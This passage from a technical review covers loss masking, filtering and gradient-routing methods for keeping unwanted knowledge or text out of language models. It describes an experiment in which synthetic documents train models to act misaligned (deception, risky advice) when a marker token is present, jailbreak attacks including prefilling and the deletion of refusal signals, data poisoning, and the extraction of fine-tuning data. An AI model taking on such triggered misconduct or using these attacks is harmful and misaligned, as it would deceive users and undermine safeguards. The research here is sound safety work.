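
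Removal also limits what the model learns from words the classifier misses, which complicates the comparison. For example, the classifier might flag "Metformin" and "diabetes" in the sentence "Metformin lowers blood sugar in people with diabetes" but miss "lowers blood sugar". With a mask, the model reads "Metformin" and trains normally on the three missed words, so it learns what the drug does. With removal, it reads a placeholder and learns only that something medical lowers blood sugar. Some of the difference between the two models may therefore come from missed words, which teach the model more in their original context.

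These results don't suggest that masking pushed medical knowledge below the level of a model never shown medical data. The paper's nearest equivalent to such a model is one trained with that data removed. Where the text allows a comparison, the masked model had the same medical ability as that model or slightly more. The huge slowdown is relative to the fully trained model.

### What label misses cost

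Masked words give a model almost no training signal, so it must learn most of its medicine from other tokens. Some of these are in text that rightly falls outside the definition, and the rest are medical tokens that the classifier failed to flag. Each missed use of a rare word outweighs many harmless continuations, as the gradient equations predict.

To measure the effect, Rathi and Radford took the labels from their best classifier and flipped some of them at random, in both directions. If a share $a$ of the labels was right to begin with and a share $r$ is then flipped, the new error rate is

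$$1 - a(1-r) - r(1-a)$$

With $a = 0.89$, flipping one label in ten raises the error rate from 11% to about 19%. The researchers trained a series of models with up to 521 million weights for each noise level.

The slowdown fell as a power law in the error rate, so each doubling of the error rate divided the slowdown by the same factor. Additional labeling errors therefore reduce the slowdown most when the labels are accurate. Suppose, for illustration, that the slowdown is inversely proportional to the square of the error rate and is 10,000 at an error rate of 2%. It would be 2,500 at 4% and 100 at 20%. Going from 2% to 4% would reduce it by 7,500, while going from 20% to 40% would reduce it by only 75.

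A power law is reasonable to expect if the missed tokens act like a small set of medical training text, because the size of that set grows in proportion to the misses and loss tends to follow a power law in the amount of training text. A better classifier might then bring large gains, but the experiment could not test this because its cleanest labels already disagreed with the reference 11% of the time. A related test points in that direction. When the researchers compared several classifiers, each set to flag exactly 20% of tokens, the more accurate ones withheld more medical knowledge for the same loss of knowledge in other subjects.

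Random flips imitate real classifier mistakes imperfectly because they scatter single trained words through passages that are otherwise masked. A real classifier is more likely to miss a whole passage of a kind it doesn't recognise, such as slang or an unusual branch of the subject, and the model then trains on every word of it. The model probably learns more from whole passages than from scattered words, so a real classifier could do worse than random flips at the same error rate.

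Turning the mask on late has an effect much like missing every label in the first part of training. In models of up to 521 million weights, starting the mask 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective than masking from the start. Most of what the models learned early seems to have stayed, just as the 405-billion-weight Llama model still knew Wikipedia articles it had already learned after masked training. If the later harmless text actively suppressed medical knowledge, the remaining 60% of training should have made up for much of the delay.

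### A stricter threshold and its price

A classifier scores each token, and the developer chooses the score above which a token counts as medical. Lowering that threshold catches more medical tokens but also flags more harmless ones. For example, suppose that 150,000 of a million tokens are medical. At one threshold, the classifier catches 90% of them, and 90% of the tokens it flags are medical. It misses 15,000 medical tokens and masks 15,000 harmless ones, which is under 2% of the harmless text. At a lower threshold, it catches 99% of the medical tokens, but only half of the tokens it flags are medical. It misses 1,500 medical tokens and masks 148,500 harmless ones, or about 17% of the harmless text.

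Rathi and Radford tested this with loss masking at several thresholds, again in models of up to 521 million weights. Stricter masks withheld more medical text and, in large enough models, came closer to the ideal of high loss on medical text and low loss on everything else. They argue that a strict mask drops nearly all medical text but only some harmless text, and a large enough model can learn the harmless subjects from what remains.

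Masking also worsened performance on every subject. A developer can recover some of that performance with more compute, as with the goldfish loss. Performance should drop most on subjects close to the flagged one, because the classifier makes most of its mistakes there.

Filtering out real dangerous material can also discard a lot of harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a classifier for hazardous biology that had to flag more than 8% of all training data to catch 98% of the dangerous documents, and only 44% of what it flagged was dangerous.

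Token classifiers can learn from rough labels. Rathi and Radford also trained them on labels that covered whole sentences or documents, and models filtered with these classifiers were only slightly worse than those filtered with classifiers trained on token-level labels. A large token classifier trained on the labels of a tiny one made fewer mistakes than the tiny one, whereas document classifiers trained in the same way got worse.

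### Adding a penalty on top of filtering

Another way to deal with misses is to also train the model against the subject. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) start by observing that filtering gives a model "no explicit signal" about how to behave on the withheld subject. Its behaviour on that subject then depends on what it learns from the remaining text, as it does with a loss mask.

They repeated the medical task with models of 113 million to 1 billion weights. They ranked the FineWeb-Edu documents by medical content and removed the top 20% by number of tokens. As a penalty, the model took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical quarter of the removed text after every 50 ordinary training steps. The table shows how much three treatments raised the loss of the largest models compared with an unfiltered model of the same size. Higher values are better in the first column and worse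 in the other two.

| Treatment, 1 billion weights | Correct answers to medical questions | Correct answers to biology questions | General educational text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +1.27 | +0.44 | −0.02 |
| Token-level removal | +3.04 | +1.01 | +0.06 |
| Document filtering with penalty | +4.09 | +0.59 | +0.01 |

The penalty lowered the probability of correct medical answers more than either kind of filtering did, as suppression should, and it hurt biology less than token-level removal did. The medical questions came from separate exams and benchmarks, so the effect reached well beyond the penalised pages.

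Document filtering leaves medical sentences in mostly harmless pages, and part of the gap between the first and third rows may arise because the penalty undoes some of what the model learns from them. Glarou and Jaggi point out that the penalty can do this only as far as its effect spreads beyond the penalised documents, and that harmless documents penalised by mistake train the model against useful material. They did not vary the quality of the classifier, so how quickly these errors add up is unknown.

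The measure in the first column, the loss on the words of the correct answer, also favours a penalty, for the same reason that raw loss favours a mask. Gradient ascent directly lowers the probability of medical words, so a model could score badly here even if it can still identify the right answer. Multiple-choice accuracy would help show whether it can, but Glarou and Jaggi used the loss because accuracy in models this small can stay close to chance.

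### Sending the learning to weights that are later deleted

Masking, removal and penalties all rely on labels to identify unwanted text, so the model still learns from any text the labels miss. Shilov and colleagues try to make the missed text less harmful without finding it. Their method, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), lets the model learn the unwanted subject but steers that learning into a small part of the network, which the developer deletes after training. Despite its similar name, SGTM leaves the loss unmasked, so the model trains at full strength to predict every flagged word.

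Each layer of a language model contains attention heads and hidden units, which process the heads' output. SGTM reserves a few of each for the unwanted subject. In the first experiment, it reserved one of 32 heads and 64 of 2,048 hidden units in each layer. Training then treats three kinds of text differently.

| Text | When the model makes its prediction | Weights that the update changes |
|---|---|---|
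| Labelled as the unwanted subject | the whole network works | only the reserved weights |
| Labelled as another subject | the reserved weights are set to zero | only the ordinary weights |
| No label | the whole network works | all weights |

The first row sends knowledge of the unwanted subject into the reserved weights, and the second trains the ordinary weights to work without them. When training ends, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero. The developer could also keep a copy with the reserved weights intact for trusted users such as medical researchers. With a mask or a filter, this would require a second training run.

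Missed text falls into the third row, so it can change the ordinary weights. To limit this, the method relies on an effect called absorption, which earlier work on this family of methods, known as gradient routing, had conjectured. Once the reserved weights hold most of what the model knows about the subject, the model uses them heavily when it processes an unlabelled passage on that subject, so most of what it learns from the passage should go there too.

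To test this, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million weights on simple children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to withhold Spanish. They knew the language of every story, so they could choose exactly how much Spanish to leave unlabelled. Before measuring the loss, they fitted a correction to the trained model's logits, because a model could otherwise appear to have forgotten Spanish merely by giving Spanish words very low scores. Rathi and Radford had the same concern about raw loss.

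With ordinary filtering, the model's loss on Spanish fell quickly once even a few percent of the Spanish text got past the filter. With SGTM, it fell much more slowly. When 1% of the Spanish text was unlabelled, SGTM withheld Spanish almost as well as a perfect filter, but the model was slightly worse at English. Its final English loss was about what a filtered model reached 80% of the way through training.

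The researchers also calculated how much ordinary training text would have the same effect as the missed text. With a fifth of the Spanish unlabelled, the model trained on 144 million Spanish tokens without any protection. Its loss on Spanish matched that of a normal model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% as many. The researchers call this ratio leakage. Filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because a filtered model learns from missed text as any model would. SGTM's leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and it was lower in larger models across a range from 8 to 64 million weights.

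The gradients gave some evidence of absorption. Unlabeled Spanish text changed a trained model's reserved weights far more, relative to their size, than English text did. The ordinary weights received updates of similar size from both languages, so update size alone can't explain why so little Spanish leaked into them. The direction of the updates probably matters as well, but the researchers did not measure it.

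The second experiment used real label errors. Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-weight model on English Wikipedia and tried to withhold biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. Wikipedia's own classifier gave each article one topic label, so biology inside an article on medicine or a national park was not labelled as biology. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which deleted biology articles, and a strict one, which also deleted articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

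SGTM gave a higher loss on biology than either filter at any given loss on other subjects. On medicine, chemistry and the environment, its final loss fell between those of the two filters. It kept some of the knowledge that the strict filter removed, but learned less biology from articles on those subjects than the model with the weak filter did. The higher biology loss was spread across many words, rather than coming from a few that the model could no longer predict.

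The method slowed training on general knowledge by about 5% to 6%. The weak and strict filters slightly improved general knowledge, since the same compute went to fewer subjects.

These experiments are small, with a largest model that has about a seventh of the weights of the largest one in the medical study. They measure only loss, with no exam questions or written answers. The two studies also differ in emphasis about what happens at scale. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective relative to unfiltered training as models grew, though they warn that much larger models might learn a dangerous skill from a few missed samples. Shilov and colleagues think this is likely. They cite research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful training text, which found that the number of samples needed stays roughly constant as models grow. Both findings could be right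 about different kinds of harm, because a few hundred documents may be enough to teach a narrow behaviour but far too few to teach medicine.

The main comparisons for SGTM are with filtering and older gradient routing, not with a loss mask. A mask would probably do no better than filtering when labels are noisy, because it depends on the same labels and gives the words those labels miss more of their original context. SGTM is harder to add to an existing training run than a loss mask, which needs only a list of tokens to skip. With SGTM, the developer must decide before training which subject to isolate and how much of the network to set aside for it.

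## Fine-tuning experiments: names, special tokens and marked mistakes

Before fine-tuning, a model may already write the words a developer wants to keep out. Researchers can measure how often it writes them before and after training with a mask to see whether masking can lower the rate. Most of the pretraining experiments could not test this.

### Authors the model can describe but rarely names

Wang and colleagues ran such a test by masking authors' names in TOFU, a collection of questions and answers about invented authors. The names were a small stand-in for copyrighted works that a model should know about but not reproduce. One question is what an author called Roshni Rahman is best known for. The reference answer begins with her name, then describes her books as chick lit dealing with women's issues and personal growth.

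The researchers fine-tuned OLMo 1B for three passes on the answers alone and then prompted it with the questions. An output counted as naming an author if it contained the first or last name of anyone in the dataset. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, judged whether the answers were correct. The researchers had checked its judgments against their own on only 15 responses.

| Model | Outputs that name an author | Fully correct answers | Answers with some correct information |
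|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B before fine-tuning | 57.5% | 3.5% | 15.5% |
| Normal fine-tuning | 34.3% | 28.2% | 51.4% |
| Mask on names | 4.1% | 20.8% | 44.0% |
| Unlikelihood loss on names | 1.5% | 22.3% | 43.6% |

The mask alone lowered the rate to 53 points below the starting model's, and the unlikelihood loss lowered it less than three points further. Relative to normal training, masking achieved 92% of the penalty's reduction here, compared with about 60% in the toxicity runs by Coalson and colleagues.

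The masked model also learned most of the facts. It gained 17 points in fully correct answers, compared with 25 for normal fine-tuning, and any question that asks for an author's name would lower its score. When asked about Rahman, it answered that "she" is best known for writing chick lit. So the model learned to connect Rahman's name with the facts about her from seeing the name in its training text, without being trained to produce it.

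### Why the names disappeared

Wang and colleagues conclude that "removing the incentive to generate certain tokens is sufficient" to discourage a model from writing them. That explains why the masked model used names less often than the normally trained one, which was rewarded for using them. It does not explain why the masked model also used names less often than the starting model, which mostly copied them from the questions. OLMo had learned to copy in pretraining, so fine-tuning had not supplied that incentive and could not remove it. If the mask had only withheld a signal and nothing else had changed, the rate of name use should have stayed near 57.5%.

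A more likely explanation, though Wang and colleagues did not test it, is that the unmasked words taught the model to use other words where a name could go. The answer about Rahman names her once and then refers to "her work" and "her books". The mask removes the name from the loss but not the pronouns, so the model repeatedly learns to use a pronoun after an author has been named. At test time the question has already named the author when the answer begins, so the context is similar. Through the softmax, raising the pronoun's probability lowers the name's.

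The sample outputs fit this account: the masked model mostly used "he" or "she", or left the subject out. The account helps explain why normal fine-tuning lowered the rate too, since that model trained on the same pronouns.

This might also explain why masking had a much larger effect here than in the Reddit experiment, where toxicity probably did not fall below its starting level. The downward push on a word grows with its probability, so a name at 50% gets a push fifty times as strong as an insult at 1%.

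A further run could separate the two explanations by masking the pronouns as well as the names and leaving everything else the same. If removing the incentive is enough, the rate should stay near 4%. If training on the pronouns caused the drop, the rate should climb back towards its starting level. It might not climb all the way, because some answers open with other words, such as "Critics have praised", and training on these would still make a name less likely. Recording the probability of the name at the start of each answer would also help.

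Names are an easy case for loss masking because English has short, common substitutes, such as "she", that fit almost anywhere a name does, and the training answers contain many of them. Masking insults may work similarly wherever the data contains polite ways to continue the same sentence. Step-by-step instructions for something dangerous have no comparable substitute.

### A marker that the model reads but never learns to write

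*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* masks the loss on a single invented token and applies the ordinary loss to the harmful text around it. The token marks a context in which unsafe behaviour is permitted. The researchers wanted the model to associate unsafe behaviour with the token, so that it would behave well whenever the token was absent.

They used a base model from Nvidia's Nemotron family with 120 billion weights and trained it in three stages:

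1. The model trained on 600 million tokens. Half came from synthetic documents in which AI systems do harmful things when the token is present and behave normally otherwise, and half from text it had already seen in pretraining. The mask dropped the token from the loss wherever it was the target.
2. The model trained on 200,000 ordinary conversations, none of which contained the token.
3. The model trained on about 18,400 conversations in which an assistant gives risky medical, financial or sporting advice. The token appeared in the system prompt, the standing instruction that comes before a conversation.

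The researchers then tested the model without the token. It gave risky advice on 21% of new questions of the same kind, compared with 49% for a model not trained on the synthetic documents. On broader tests, covering things like deception and compliance with forbidden requests, 17% of the first model's answers were misaligned, meaning they showed harmful aims or conduct. The comparison model's rate was 41%.

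To measure the mask's effect, the researchers trained a second version of the 120-billion-weight model, identical except that the mask was off. The two models behaved equally well before the risky-advice stage. After it, the researchers describe the masked model as "markedly safer" when the token was absent, and they present the comparison as a chart. The masked model also kept slightly more general ability, and it picked up harmless features of the advice data, such as writing in German or in verse, about as well as the unmasked model.

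The comparison averages over five versions of the advice data but uses only one pair of models. Repeating the masked recipe with a fresh sample of documents gave rates of 26% and 19% instead of 21% and 17%. A gap of a few points between the twins could therefore be chance, although the word "markedly" suggests a larger gap.

The mask can only have affected training in the first stage, because the ordinary conversations never contain the token and the risky-advice stage has it only in the system prompt, where there is no loss to mask. So the twins differ in whether the synthetic documents trained them to predict the token. This difference changed how they behaved much later, in conversations without the token, through a mechanism the researchers call "poorly understood".

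Two guesses seem plausible. First, the unmasked model learns to predict the token after phrases like "the AI assistant is operating in". Its hidden states may then come to encode that prediction in any text about an AI assistant, including an ordinary system prompt, which could cause some of the unsafe behaviour. Second, the unmasked model may sometimes write the token itself, which would put it in the unsafe context. The researchers say they used a new token partly because a developer can block a model from writing it.

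Counting how often each twin writes the token would test the second guess, but the researchers measured the models' behaviour rather than the token's probability. According to the gradient equations, the masked twin should give the token a very low probability, as Jamba did with its opening marker.

The experiment also provides little evidence about whether masking makes harmful text less likely, because the mask covered only the marker. The model still trained at full strength on the harmful behaviour in the documents and later on the risky advice. When the researchers put the token back into the system prompt, misalignment rose to about the level of the comparison model under the same prompt. Related words had some of the same effect. The token's written form contains the word "quarantine", and the table gives results for system prompts that instead placed the assistant in a "mode" with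 an ordinary English name.

| System prompt | Risky advice | Misaligned answers on other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ("You are an AI assistant.") | 21% | 17% |
| Sandbox mode | 38% | 27% |
| Simulation mode | 43% | 33% |
| Quarantine mode | 51% | 37% |

The instructions for writing the synthetic documents banned the English word "quarantine" outside the token itself. One variant replaced the risky-advice conversations with reinforcement learning in which a judge model rewarded dangerous advice. The models in that variant still began to describe their own state with the word "quarantine". Masking one token does not stop a model from expressing the token's meaning in other words.

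### Mistakes that the training text corrects

Unlike most harmful text, mistakes in mathematics can come with corrections. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model learns to correct itself when its training data contains errors immediately followed by the right step, and whether developers need to mask those errors.

They generated school-level maths problems with a program. Each sentence of a solution names a quantity and computes it from quantities that are already known. A mistake consists of naming a quantity that the solution cannot compute yet. Before each sentence, the program inserted such a false start with probability $r$, followed by a special marker meaning "go back". It then repeated the draw, so a sentence could have several false starts. The average number per sentence is

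$$r + r^2 + r^3 + \dots = \frac{r}{1-r}$$

This gives one false start for every four sentences at $r = 0.2$ and one for every sentence at $r = 0.5$. In the masked version, the loss excluded the false starts but included the marker and the correct step after it. The program had inserted every mistake, so the labels were perfect and the mask missed none.

The researchers trained a model from scratch for each setting and always used the same number of training tokens, so data with more mistakes contained fewer problems. The table shows accuracy averaged over all their tests, many of which used longer problems than any in training.

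| Probability of a false start, $r$ | No mask | Mask on false starts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no mistakes in the data) | 91.8% | – |
| 0.05 | 93.3% | 93.1% |
| 0.1 | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| 0.2 | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| 0.5 | 97.5% | 97.7% |

More mistakes in the training data made the models more accurate, and masking those mistakes made almost no difference. The masked models did clearly better than the model trained without mistakes, which answered the researchers' question of whether masking would reduce the data to plain correct solutions. The masked models still received the false starts as input, and from them learned when to write the marker and what to write next.

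Ye and colleagues also counted how often the models wrote the marker, which measures how many mistakes they made and detected. At $r = 0.2$, the model trained without a mask wrote it fewer than 0.3 times per problem, even on long problems. At $r = 0.5$, it wrote the marker two to four times per problem. Masking lowered this count, so the masked mistakes were less frequent than they would have been with normal training. The count cannot be used to compare these models with one trained only on correct solutions, because that model never writes the marker, even when it makes a mistake.

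Even the unmasked count is low, although the training text at $r = 0.5$ averaged one false start per sentence. The researchers explain why with an example. Suppose two correct steps and eight wrong ones are possible, and half of the training sentences start wrongly. Each correct step then has a probability of 25% and each wrong one about 6%. A program that favours the most probable option will pick a correct step nearly every time, although the model gives mistakes a total probability of 50%. The count of mistakes is therefore a poor measure of their probability, just as greedy decoding could hide changes in the probability of an insult.

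The gradient equations imply that masking should work especially well here. After each masked false start, the solution returns to almost the same point and continues with a correct, unmasked step, so the loss trains the model on the right continuation in a very similar context. A forum post that contains an insult has no such continuation, so the result probably overstates how well masking would work on toxic text.

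The mask mattered more when Ye and colleagues fine-tuned a model trained only on correct solutions, which had an accuracy of 91.8% before fine-tuning. The fine-tuning data had $r = 0.2$. They used LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains small added matrices whose rank limits how much the model can change.

| Rank of the added matrices (attention / token vectors) | No mask | Mask on false starts |
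|---|---|---|
| 4 / 8 | 85.2% | 90.5% |
| 16 / 32 | 89.6% | 92.0% |
| 64 / 128 | 91.1% | 92.6% |
| 256 / 512 | 91.8% | 92.7% |
| All weights trained | 96.9% | 96.9% |

With the smallest matrices, normal fine-tuning lowered the model's accuracy by more than six points, while masked fine-tuning left it close to its starting level. We would expect this if normal training teaches the model to write false starts and masking only keeps it from learning them. Accuracy is only an indirect measure of that, since a model can make a mistake, go back and still reach the right answer. The researchers argue that correcting mistakes requires large changes to the model's internal computation, which would explain why small updates did not teach it. Writing more mistakes may be easier to learn, in which case a small update without a mask would teach the model to make more mistakes but not to correct them.

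They also tried an easier way to make the data. The program created fake mistakes by copying the opening of a later sentence from the same solution and putting the "go back" marker after it. Some of these were correct steps that came too early. At $r = 0.2$ accuracy was about 95%, nearly as good as with real mistakes. At $r = 0.5$ it fell to 74.6% without a mask and 73.1% with one. The mask kept the model from training on the fake mistakes as targets, but they stayed in its input, and it still learned to write "go back" after steps that were sometimes correct. Yuan and colleagues found the same limit when they masked wrong words in ordinary text and the damage remained.

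### Holding probabilities where they were

Masking a token does not keep the model's prediction there from changing, because training on other tokens can still shift it. To preserve the prediction, a developer has to add a loss term that penalizes changes to it. *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens* (Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues, 2025) uses such a term while training a model to flag its own harmful answers with a special token, so that the rest of what it writes stays the same.

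Their token is almost the reverse of the masked marker in the Nemotron experiment, because it works only if the model learns to write it. The researchers took harmful answers, inserted the flag at a random point in each and trained the model with three terms:

- **Before the flag:** from a set minimum distance into the answer up to the insertion point, an ordinary cross-entropy loss trains the model to write the flag at every position.
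- **After the flag:** the model should predict the rest of the harmful answer exactly as the starting model would have done without the flag.
- **On harmless conversations:** the model should predict everything as the starting model does.

The second and third terms use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities $p$ has moved from a reference set $q$:

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p_v \ln \frac{p_v}{q_v}$$

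It is zero when the two sets are equal and positive otherwise. Its gradient on the logit of token $v$ is $p_v\,(\ln (p_v/q_v) - D)$.

The earlier worked example shows how this differs from a mask. One training step on a harmless sentence lowered the probability of "worthless" at the masked position from 0.2 to 0.172 and raised that of "friend" from 0.5 to 0.568. The divergence from the starting probabilities is now about 0.009. The table gives the gradient that each treatment would produce at that position on the next step. A positive gradient lowers the logit.

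| Treatment at the position | friend | worthless |
|---|---|---|
| Loss mask | 0 | 0 |
| KL term towards the starting model | +0.067 | −0.028 |
| Unlikelihood loss on "worthless" | −0.118 | +0.172 |

The mask leaves the probability of "worthless" at 0.172, and training on further harmless sentences will lower it again. The KL term pushes it back up towards 0.2, and would push it down if a missed insult elsewhere had raised it. A KL term therefore comes closer than a mask to keeping harmful text exactly as likely as before. It takes more compute, because training must also run the starting model to get the reference probabilities. It is also useless in pretraining from scratch, where the starting model's predictions are random.

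The flag's own loss keeps the harmful answer in the context up to the insertion point but makes the flag the target at each position. This raises the flag's logit and lowers the logits of all other words, including the harmful word that comes next in the text. The harmful opening is therefore neither masked nor trained on normally. Xhonneux and colleagues note that none of their three loss terms makes a harmful continuation more likely.

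The experiments tested the method on three chat models with three billion weights or more: Llama 3.2, Mistral and Phi-3.5. The attacks used 159 harmful requests, and an attack counted as failed if the model refused or if the probability of the flag passed 0.1% (1% for Mistral). The method stopped nearly all attacks in which the user asked repeatedly or wrote the first words of a compliant answer for the model to continue. Scores on general knowledge and reasoning stayed close to the original models'. Attackers with access to the weights could still succeed against Mistral and Phi-3.5 by deleting the model's internal signal for refusal.

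A mask probably helps least against attacks that supply the opening of the answer. The flag does not make the rest of the harmful answer less likely either. It is a signal for whoever runs the model to withhold the answer, so the method protects only models that users reach through a company's servers. The researchers did not report how likely the harmful words were before and after training, so the evidence that the KL terms kept predictions from shifting comes from the benchmark scores, which measure harmless tasks.

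## What released models show

Most released chat models have been through a form of loss masking. Developers turn a pretrained model into an assistant by fine-tuning it on sample conversations, and many compute the loss only on the assistant's replies. During fine-tuning, the model reads the user's messages but isn't trained to predict them. If masking worked like a penalty, these models should have become bad at writing user messages, whereas if it is abstention, they should still write them roughly as well as they did after pretraining.

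*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) confirms that Meta masked the loss on prompts during supervised fine-tuning and used the ordinary cross-entropy loss on replies. During direct preference optimization, Meta also masked formatting tokens such as the marker that ends a reply. These tokens occur in both the preferred and the rejected reply, so leaving them in the loss trains the model to make them both more and less likely. When Meta left them in, models sometimes repeated the end of a reply or broke off abruptly.

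### Requests from an empty template

A chat template formats a conversation for a chat model, using special tokens to mark where each message starts and ends and to label the speaker as "user" or "assistant". Normally a person supplies the user's message and the model writes only the reply. *Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) gave models only the opening of the template, up to where the user's message would begin, and let them continue. The models wrote a request and then stopped. *Magpie* then put each request into a fresh template and had the same model answer it.

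They collected 4 million requests with replies in this way, 3 million from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 1 million from Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Over half of the larger model's requests were for information, and the rest included creative writing, advice, planning and maths. Llama-3-8B-Instruct rated most of the requests average or better. The researchers say the method works even when developers have masked the loss on requests. They suspect the reason is "implicit memorization of instruction distributions" and leave the question to future research.

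The gradient equations explain much of this more simply. Pretraining on web text trains a model to predict vast numbers of questions from forums, exam papers and help pages. Masked fine-tuning adds no gradient at the user's words, so only training on the replies can change how likely the model is to write such words. The speaker label probably keeps user turns and replies well apart inside the model, so training on the replies has little effect on how it predicts user turns.

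Training on replies seems to have some influence on what models write as the user. When Xu, Jiang and colleagues had models continue a conversation as the user for several turns, the models, especially the 8B one, occasionally slipped out of the user's role. One would expect this if training on replies also makes reply-like text more likely in the user's turns. The way the models end a request may be another example, since Llama 3 has the same end-of-turn marker after requests and replies, and supervised fine-tuning trains the model to write it only after replies.

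Pretraining can't explain everything, because developers add the template's special tokens afterwards. The model must have learned that a request comes next either from fine-tuning or from the ordinary word "user" in the label. Fine-tuning can teach this despite the mask, because the gradient from each reply flows back through the model's representations of the label and the request. Giving the base model the same template would show how much fine-tuning contributed.

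Meta's report came out after the first version of *Magpie*, so the recipe it describes may differ in detail from the one used for the two models tested. A safety classifier, Llama Guard 2, flagged under 1% of the *Magpie* data as potentially harmful, but that share is hard to interpret without knowing how many harmful requests Meta's training conversations contained and how many the base model would have written.

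### Training questions that come back

A model can write plausible requests without reproducing the particular requests that the mask covered. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, tested for such reproduction. They chose OLMo 2 because its developers had published its fine-tuning data. Its supervised fine-tuning used 939,000 questions and answers.

Researchers gave the 13-billion-weight OLMo 2 the opening of its chat template, generated a million samples, and searched the fine-tuning data for the closest match to each. Comparing the texts character by character found almost no matches. They then used an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Two texts with the same meaning score close to 1, and the researchers counted a sample as memorised if it scored above 0.95. They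 conservatively estimated that the character comparison had missed at least nine tenths of the data that the method could extract.

A smaller control compared 1,000 samples generated from the template with 1,000 generated from only the marker that separates documents. The average best-match score was 0.892 with the template and 0.857 without it. The template steers the model towards its fine-tuning data, but samples generated without it also come fairly close to that data.

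In one sample, the model wrote a multiple-choice question asking for the value of 12³ × 6⁴ ÷ 432, followed by a worked solution. The fine-tuning data contains the same question with the same correct option, 5184, and nearly the same solution, but the four wrong options are 2356, 3467, 4567 and 5189, where the model wrote 2456, 4578, 6234 and 7386. The numbers in the calculation and the correct answer also occur in the solution, which counts towards the loss, while the wrong options occur only in the masked question. In another example, about interest on a bank loan, the model again reproduced the figures that the solution repeats and left out the options. This is what abstention predicts for arbitrary numbers that nothing else in the data determines. The researchers picked both examples to show where string matching fails, so the examples may not be typical.

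Barbero and colleagues conclude that models memorise training data verbatim "even if the gradients are masked". For OLMo 2, this conclusion assumes that its developers masked the questions, which the paper describes as the usual practice. The paper's second case, Open-Reasoner-Zero, doesn't require that assumption. Its developers made this 7-billion-weight model from a Qwen 2.5 base model by reinforcement learning on maths problems. The model writes an answer, a program checks it, and training adjusts the probabilities of the words the model wrote. The question serves only as context, so it gets no training signal of its own.

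Even so, some of the 100,000 samples from this model reproduced training questions word for word. The researchers also computed the probability of the 142,770 training questions under the base model and the trained model. Many were more likely under the trained model, and some rose from about $10^{-11}$ to $10^{-5}$. For a 30-token question, this is a rise in the typical probability per token from 43% to 68%. So text that gets no training signal can become much more likely, whereas the earlier experiments mostly raised the possibility that it becomes less likely.

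### Where the rise could come from

Barbero and colleagues suggest a mechanism that they call accidental gradient alignment. Write $q$ for the question and $r$ for the reply. One training step on the reply with learning rate $\eta$ changes the log-probability of the question by about

$$\Delta \log P(q) \approx \eta\; \nabla \log P(r \mid q) \cdot \nabla \log P(q)$$

The first gradient is the direction the weights move to make the reply more likely, and the second is the direction that would make the question more likely. If the two point partly the same way, training on the reply also makes the question more likely. This is the earlier formula for how training at one position affects another, applied to whole texts. The researchers present it as speculation, and the formula alone does not explain why the directions should agree.

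Their own examples suggest a reason. The sample from Open-Reasoner-Zero begins its reasoning by restating the problem, including the whole polynomial it has to divide. Any training on such a reply teaches the model to write the question's words. Each step may have little effect, because the model can copy the polynomial from the question with near certainty, which leaves little gap between prediction and target.

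Unmasked copies are at least as likely an explanation. Barbero and colleagues found that OLMo 2 was much more likely to memorise a fine-tuning sample if similar text also occurred in its pretraining data or in mid-training, a later stage on higher-quality data. Those stages normally train on every token. The model also reproduced samples more often when they existed in many versions, such as variants of the same reasoning problem. Some questions are also unmasked within the fine-tuning data. One match in the paper is a training text that asks the model to write a question for a given answer, which puts the question in the reply, where the mask doesn't cover it.

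Public copies could also explain the reinforcement learning result. A probability of $10^{-11}$ is already high for an entire question, so the Qwen base model's pretraining data may have included that problem or many like it. Barbero and colleagues measured the change on the training questions, so a general shift towards maths problems could explain part of the rise. Comparing the training questions with similar problems that the model never trained on would separate memorisation from that shift.

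All of this could happen even if the mask worked at the masked positions. Masking a text in one stage of training guarantees little if other stages contain the same text. Singh and colleagues had the same problem when they masked Wikipedia articles that Meta's largest Llama model had already learned.

### Masks that let a little through

Developers can also train partially on the user's words by multiplying the loss on them by a prompt loss weight $w$ between 0 and 1. The gradient at those words is then $w(p - y)$, so $w = 0$ gives a loss mask and $w = 1$ gives normal training.

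A small loss weight can matter a good deal for rare text. In the earlier example, 20 of 100 sentences with the same opening continued with an insult, and perfect masking brought the insult's probability close to zero. If the 20 insults instead get a weight of 0.1, they count as two full-weight insults against 80 harmless continuations, and the probability ends up near 2.4%. A mask whose labels miss two of the 20 insults gives the same result.

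The main reason to give the prompt some weight in the loss is that it can make a better assistant. Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024), in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, varied this weight for models trained on data with short replies and found that performance rose and then fell as the weight increased. Weights between 0.01 and 0.5 worked best on multiple-choice questions and tasks with short answers, while weights near 1 worked better on tasks with long answers. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) reports similar results for five language models and three fine-tuning datasets. A low to moderate prompt weight gave the best models, which were also better starting points for preference training. The usual full mask often did worse and left models more sensitive to how a user phrased a prompt.

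These benchmarks grade answers, so they don't show how likely the models became to write a user's message themselves. They do make released models weaker evidence about masking, because a developer may have had good reason to give the prompts some weight. Huerta-Enochian and Ko note that some commercial fine-tuning services let customers set this weight and that OpenAI had recently removed the setting from its own service.

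### A model masked from the start

Apertus is a stronger case, because Hernández-Cano and colleagues published its data, code and training settings. They trained two models, with 8 and 70 billion weights, from scratch on 15 trillion tokens of text in over 1,800 languages. They used the goldfish loss, which masks tokens according to a hash of the text before them. The mask excluded about one token in 50 from the loss, or roughly 0.3 trillion tokens.

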